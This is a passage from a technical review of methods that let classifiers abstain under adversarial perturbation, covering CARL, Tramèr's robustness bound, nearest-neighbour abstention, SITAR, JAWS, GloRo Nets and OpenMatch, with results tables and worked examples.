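- Adversarial error is the share of images that an attacker can alter, within a set limit, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Abstaining on an altered image doesn't count.

A classifier that always abstains has a natural error of 100% and an adversarial error of zero.

Their baseline takes an adversarially trained classifier and abstains on every image within a distance $\gamma^*$ of the decision boundary. Let $F(t)$ be the share of images whose distance from the boundary is below $t$, counting distances as negative for misclassified images. If an attacker can move an image by up to $\epsilon$, then

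$$\text{natural error}=F(\gamma^*),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le F(\epsilon-\gamma^*).$$

The bound holds because the attacker has to push the image over the boundary and another $\gamma^*$ beyond it to leave the abstention zone. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon=8/255$ per pixel and $\gamma^*=4/255$, Laidlaw and Feizi's estimated distribution of distances gives a natural error of 36% and an adversarial error of at most 36%. They measured a natural error of 37.1% and an adversarial error of 29.2%.

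The baseline requires a lot of computation, because it has to run an attack on every input to estimate the distance to the boundary. CARL needs no such step, since the network learns where to abstain. For an image $x$ with label $y$, its training loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\,\ell(\tilde x)+\eta\,\Big\lVert\nabla_x\big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i\big)\Big\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. In the next term, $\tilde x$ is an altered version of the image, and one choice of $\ell$ is $-\log(p_y+p_a)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the right class and $p_a$ is the probability of abstaining. If the altered image gets $p_y = 0.05$ and $p_a = 0.85$, this loss is 0.11. If both are 0.05, it is 2.30. The other choice of $\ell$ multiplies $-\log p_y$ by $-\log p_a$.

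The last term is a Jacobian penalty on the correct class's lead over the runner-up. When the runner-up is the abstain class, this lead is the answer margin, so the penalty flattens the quantity that has to change for the network to switch from answering to abstaining. With $\eta=0.02$, the penalty on CIFAR-10 is about 0.64 times the first-order estimate of the largest drop in the lead that an allowed attack could cause.

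### What CARL achieved

The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The CARL rows use the first choice of $\ell$, and the last column gives the share of pure-noise images that the classifier rejected.

| Method | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Adversarial error (%) | Noise rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, never abstains | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 | 0.0 |
| Baseline, $\gamma^*=4/255$ | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 | 94.0 |
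| Baseline, $\gamma^*=8/255$ | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 | 100.0 |
| CARL, $\lambda=1/2$ | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 | 0.0 |
| CARL, $\lambda=1$ | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 | 100.0 |
| CARL, $\lambda=4$ | 54.3 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 13.9 | 100.0 |

CARL's clearest advantage is on ordinary images. With $\lambda=1$, it answers 69.9% of them, the same share as the baseline with $\gamma^*=4/255$, but its selective risk is 2.6% instead of 10.0%. However, its adversarial error is higher. With the other choice of $\ell$ and $\lambda=1/2$, CARL classifies slightly more ordinary images correctly than this baseline (64.4%) and has a slightly lower adversarial error (28.2%). The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, because Laidlaw and Feizi attacked CARL in six ways and the baseline in only one.

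In exchange for this robustness, CARL answers far fewer images than an ordinary classifier with about the same selective risk. In the earlier comparison of reject options, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier using only its highest class probability had a selective risk of 2.9% at 90% coverage.

On MNIST, CARL and the baseline without abstention both classified 98.4% of ordinary digits correctly, but CARL's adversarial error was 3.8% and the baseline's was 8.0%. The baseline reduced its adversarial error to 0.6% by abstaining on 5% of digits, while CARL's never fell below 3.4%. The published MNIST results for $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=16$ are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

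CARL rejected nearly all noise images in every setting except $\lambda=1/2$ on CIFAR-10, where it hardly used the abstain class. The baseline also rejected at least 90% of the noise images whenever it could abstain, so learning to abstain isn't necessary for rejecting noise. Noise is an easy test, since it looks nothing like a photograph.

Every CARL network was trained with the same Jacobian penalty. Laidlaw and Feizi report that it improved generalisation, but give no results without the penalty. The experiments show that a network can learn to abstain under a Jacobian penalty of this strength, but not whether the penalty helped or harmed abstention.

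### Why abstention permits a gentler slope

Suppose inputs lie on a line, with a training example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1, and an attacker can move either by 0.4. A network that must always answer has to choose A up to 0.4 and B from 0.6 onwards. If the winning class must lead by at least 1 in each region, A's lead over B has to go from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.2, which is a slope of magnitude 10.

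With an abstain class, the network only has to answer A at 0 and avoid answering A from 0.6 onwards. The score of A minus the abstain score can fall from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.6, so a slope of 3.3 is enough. The same holds for B, with the positions mirrored. If the attacker can move an input by 0.6, the two regions overlap, and a network that must always answer cannot succeed. A network that can abstain still can, with a slope of 5.

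In two or more dimensions, a network that must always answer may need a boundary that weaves between the regions around its training examples, while one that can abstain may be able to put a straight abstention band between the classes. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest this is one reason CARL beats their baseline, which keeps the winding boundary and adds a band around it.

The extra room doesn't help with the Duval and Davis questions. If the Davis question is in the training data as one to abstain on, the change from answering to abstaining still has to fit between the two questions. If it isn't, but lies within the attacker's range of the Duval question, CARL treats it as an altered Duval question. Both "1968" and abstention then count as right, so training doesn't favor abstention.

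### How much robustness can abstention buy?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that abstention at most doubles the size of attack that a classifier can withstand, if computation is unlimited. Suppose a classifier with a reject option withstands changes of up to $\epsilon$. The following procedure turns it into one that always answers and withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$:

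1. Run the original classifier on the altered input, and use its answer if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance of $\epsilon/2$ for an input that it doesn't reject.
3. Copy the answer from there.

The search must succeed, because the unaltered input is within that distance and the classifier answers it correctly. Any other input it can find is within $\epsilon$ of the unaltered input, where the classifier either rejects or answers correctly. The example on the line shows the same factor of two. The required slope with abstention and an attack of 0.4 was 3.3, the same as without abstention for an attack of 0.2.

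The search would take far too much computation for a real network, but the theorem is useful for checking published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 methods for detecting adversarial changes. For 12 of them, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. CARL wasn't in the survey, but it passes the same check. At most 64% of CIFAR-10 images meet the theorem's conditions in any of CARL's settings, while the best ordinary classifier in the survey reached 79% against attacks half as large.

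Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove a different limit for two classes. If the decision boundary stays fixed and the abstention region grows, adversarial error falls but natural error rises, however one chooses the region. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because natural error counts every abstention as a mistake. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 ordinary inputs right, and a larger region makes it abstain on 6 of those and on 5 of the 10 it gets wrong. Its natural error rises from 10% to 16%, although it now gives half as many wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and an abstention scores 0, its total rises from 50 to 64.

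The theorem doesn't apply when training also moves the boundary. On MNIST, some CARL networks had both lower natural error and lower adversarial error than the baseline without abstention. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that moving the boundary to gain robustness involves a similar trade-off, but it leads to more wrong answers instead of more abstention.

### Reliable abstention without a smooth network

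A network may not need to be smooth to abstain reliably. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) consider networks in which a tiny change to the input can move the internal features by any distance. They assume the attacker controls how far the features move but not the direction, which is random.

Any classifier that cannot abstain fails in this setting. In a very large ball of feature space, at least one class occupies no more than half the volume. A long enough random move from an example of that class therefore has a probability of nearly one half of ending outside the class.

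A simple rule with abstention does much better: copy the label of the nearest training example if its features are within a distance $\tau$, and otherwise abstain. To cause an error, the attacker has to land within $\tau$ of an example from another class, and a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never leads there. If $\tau$ is small enough, the probability of an error is at most

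$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2-n_3}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $r$ is the distance to the nearest example from another class, $n_2$ is the number of features, $n_3$ is the number of dimensions in which the attacker can move, and $c$ is a constant. With 50,000 examples, 512 features, one attack dimension and a fraction of 0.9 in the brackets, the bound is about $2\times10^{-19}$. If the fraction exceeds 1, the bound is useless.

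On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image against an ordinary linear classifier applied to the features. With $\tau=2$, the nearest-neighbour rule had an adversarial error of 4.8% and abstained on 3.3% of unaltered images. This required first deleting every training example within a distance of 2 of an example from another class. Without the deletions, adversarial error was 33.4%.

The guarantee requires well-separated classes, a meaningful distance between features and an attacker who can't choose the direction of the change. Replacing "Duval" with "Davis" isn't a random change, and it may alter the features only slightly. If the training data contained both questions, with unanswerable questions as a separate class, the cleaning step would delete both because they are too close together. The system might then abstain on the Duval question too.

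### Penalising only the irrelevant directions

A targeted penalty can leave a network sensitive to the input changes that matter if someone knows which changes are irrelevant. SITAR, which Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) introduced in *Shortcut Invariance*, tries to find irrelevant directions automatically to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts, such as a background that happens to match the label in the training data.

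SITAR first compresses each image into a list of numbers $z_i$, using a network trained so that each number tends to control one aspect of the image, such as colour. It then calculates the correlation $v_i$ between each number and the label, ignoring the sign, and adds random noise in proportion to $v_i$. The classifier has to give the right label despite the noise, and its scores should change as little as possible. For small noise of strength $\alpha$, penalising the change in the scores is the same as adding

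$$\alpha^2\sum_i v_i^2\,\lVert J_i\rVert^2,$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of all the scores with respect to $z_i$. A number with a correlation of 0.72 therefore gets about 52 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.1. Training on the noisy values also adds a curvature term with the same weights.

Pal and colleagues tested SITAR on coloured MNIST digits, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour often matched the label in the training images, but this relationship was reversed in the out-of-distribution test.

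| Training images whose colour matches the label (%) | Ordinary training, test accuracy (%) | SITAR, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| 70 | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| 90 | 27.3 | 71.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 70.3 |

Noise of equal strength in every direction did not improve out-of-distribution accuracy, so the improvement depended on targeting the noise. SITAR also failed when the compressed numbers mixed colour with shape, with an accuracy of about 10%. The gains on real images varied. On Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, accuracy on the worst group rose from 23.9% to 31.0% when the training data contained no counterexamples. With features from a pretrained network and some counterexamples in the data, it rose from 72.6% to 87.3%. On tissue images from unseen hospitals, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, which is within the variation between runs.

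SITAR treats the features most correlated with the label as shortcuts, but for abstention these could be the features the network needs. For example, a feature that recorded whether the county in a question appears in the passage would correlate strongly with answerability, so SITAR would penalise it most.

A person who knows which directions are irrelevant could set the penalty's weights by hand, for example to penalise the response to a question's phrasing but not to the county name. This works only if the phrasing and the name are encoded separately. If changing the name also changes the numbers that encode the phrasing, the penalty still weakens part of the response to the name.

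### Relaxing the penalty in steep places

Another option is to vary the penalty across the input space. In *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (JAWS), Nie and Suzuki (2026) do this for networks that simulate fluids. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) describes their method as equivalent to a standard Jacobian penalty except for its adaptive weights.

A simulator predicts the next state of a fluid and then uses that prediction as its next input, so errors can build up. If each step multiplies an error by 1.02, the error is 52 times as large after 200 steps, while a factor of 0.98 shrinks it to about 2% of its original size. A network is therefore more stable if its output changes little when its input changes, but it needs to respond sharply to model a shock front, where the fluid's speed changes abruptly.

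For each location, JAWS learns two numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that set the weights of the prediction error $E$ and the Jacobian:

$$\tfrac12 e^{-s_1}E^2+\tfrac12 e^{-s_2}\lVert J\rVert_F^2+\tfrac12(s_1+s_2).$$

A large $s_2$ relaxes the penalty but adds to the last term. The loss is lowest when $e^{s_2}=\lVert J\rVert_F^2$, which makes the part that depends on the Jacobian $\tfrac12+\ln\lVert J\rVert_F$. JAWS therefore penalizes further increases in steepness less where the network is already steep. Doubling the norm adds 0.69 to the loss whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20, while a uniform penalty of $\tfrac12\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ would add 1.5 for the first change and 150 for the second.

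In a one-dimensional test with a shock, the relative error after 200 steps was 14.9% with JAWS, 20.3% with a uniform Jacobian penalty, 25.0% with no penalty and 30.3% with spectral normalisation. Nie and Suzuki tested flow past a cylinder in a fluid less viscous than any in training. Combining JAWS with training on five-step predictions lowered the error from 70.7% to 10.6%, but JAWS alone eventually damped the flow so much that it froze.

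JAWS doesn't require the locations of the shocks, but its training data must show them. The same logarithm could harm abstention. Halving a norm lowers the logarithmic term by 0.69 even when the norm is already small, so JAWS flattens regions that are already too flat much more strongly than a uniform penalty does. The best $s_1$ also reduces the weight of large errors. If a reading system ignored the county name and answered the Davis question wrongly, both adjustments would make that mistake harder to correct.

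### Rejecting inputs with a Lipschitz bound

GloRo Nets use smoothness to decide when to abstain. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a reject output whose score depends on upper bounds $K_i$ on the Lipschitz constant of each class score. If class $j$ has the highest score, the reject score is

$$z_\perp=\max_{i\neq j}\big(z_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\epsilon\big).$$

This is the highest score a rival class could reach, relative to class $j$, after a change of length $\epsilon$. The network answers only if $z_j$ is higher, which guarantees that no change of that length can alter the prediction.

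When the scores are 3 and 1, $\epsilon=0.5$ and both constants are 1, the reject score is 2, so the network answers. If both constants are 3 instead, the reject score is 4, so it abstains. For the same scores, a smoother network therefore abstains less. Dividing all the scores by 10 also divides the constants by 10, so the decision stays the same, whereas with a fixed confidence threshold this rescaling can change the decision.

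On MNIST with $\epsilon=0.3$, the network's predictions were both correct and guaranteed for 95.7% of digits. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=0.14$, 77.0% of its predictions were correct, and 58.4% were both correct and guaranteed. An ordinary network was correct on 85.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, but without any guarantees. The upper bound on the CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz constant was fairly tight, at 15.8 when the true value was at least 11.0. A looser bound would cause more unnecessary rejections.

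The method needs a distance measure and a radius within which the right answer never changes. If the Davis question falls within that radius of the Duval question and the system answers the Duval question, the underlying classifier must predict 1968 for both. The system may still reject the Davis question because a boundary is near, but training doesn't encourage this, since Leino and colleagues treat rejection as wrong for every training example. An unfamiliar input far from any boundary also gets a guaranteed answer, because the guarantee covers stability, not correctness.

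### Smoothing the outlier detector

The strongest evidence that smoothness can improve abstention comes from *OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021). *OpenMatch* trained classifiers on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, some of which belonged to unknown classes. On CIFAR-10, for example, the animals were known and the vehicles unknown. Besides the classifier, the network has a detector for each class that estimates the probability that an image belongs to that class. The system rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives a probability below 0.5.

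OpenMatch takes two random crops of each unlabelled image and penalises the squared difference between the detectors' outputs on the two crops. This is a smoothness penalty on the abstention score, and Saito and colleagues note that such losses approximate a Jacobian penalty. They also tried penalising differences in the classifier's output instead. The table shows the AUROC for separating known from unknown classes.

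| Dataset and labelled images | No smoothing | Classifier smoothed | Detector smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 per class | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10, 400 per class | 0.758 | 0.885 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 per class | 0.732 | not tested | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-30, 10% of images | 0.813 | not tested | 0.893 |

Smoothing helped in every case, and smoothing the detector helped about twice as much as smoothing the classifier. The penalty covers only changes that shouldn't affect the decision, such as cropping, which doesn't turn a picture of a truck into a picture of an animal. The unlabelled images also included some outliers, so the network trained on examples of them.

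The benefit partly extended to kinds of outliers absent from training. After training on CIFAR-10, the full method averaged 0.950 on four new datasets, compared with 0.916 for a network trained with labels for every image of the known classes. But after training on ImageNet-30, the full method scored 0.808 on flowers, while the network trained with all the labels scored 0.882.

Saito and colleagues acknowledge that OpenMatch can struggle with outliers that look like known classes, and near misses are an extreme case. The choice of transformation would also matter more for text than for images. Rewordings that keep names, numbers and negations would be a reasonable substitute for crops. Deleting random words would be a poor one, because removing "Davis" from one question and "Duval" from the other could make them identical, and the penalty would then push the detector to treat the two original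 questions alike.
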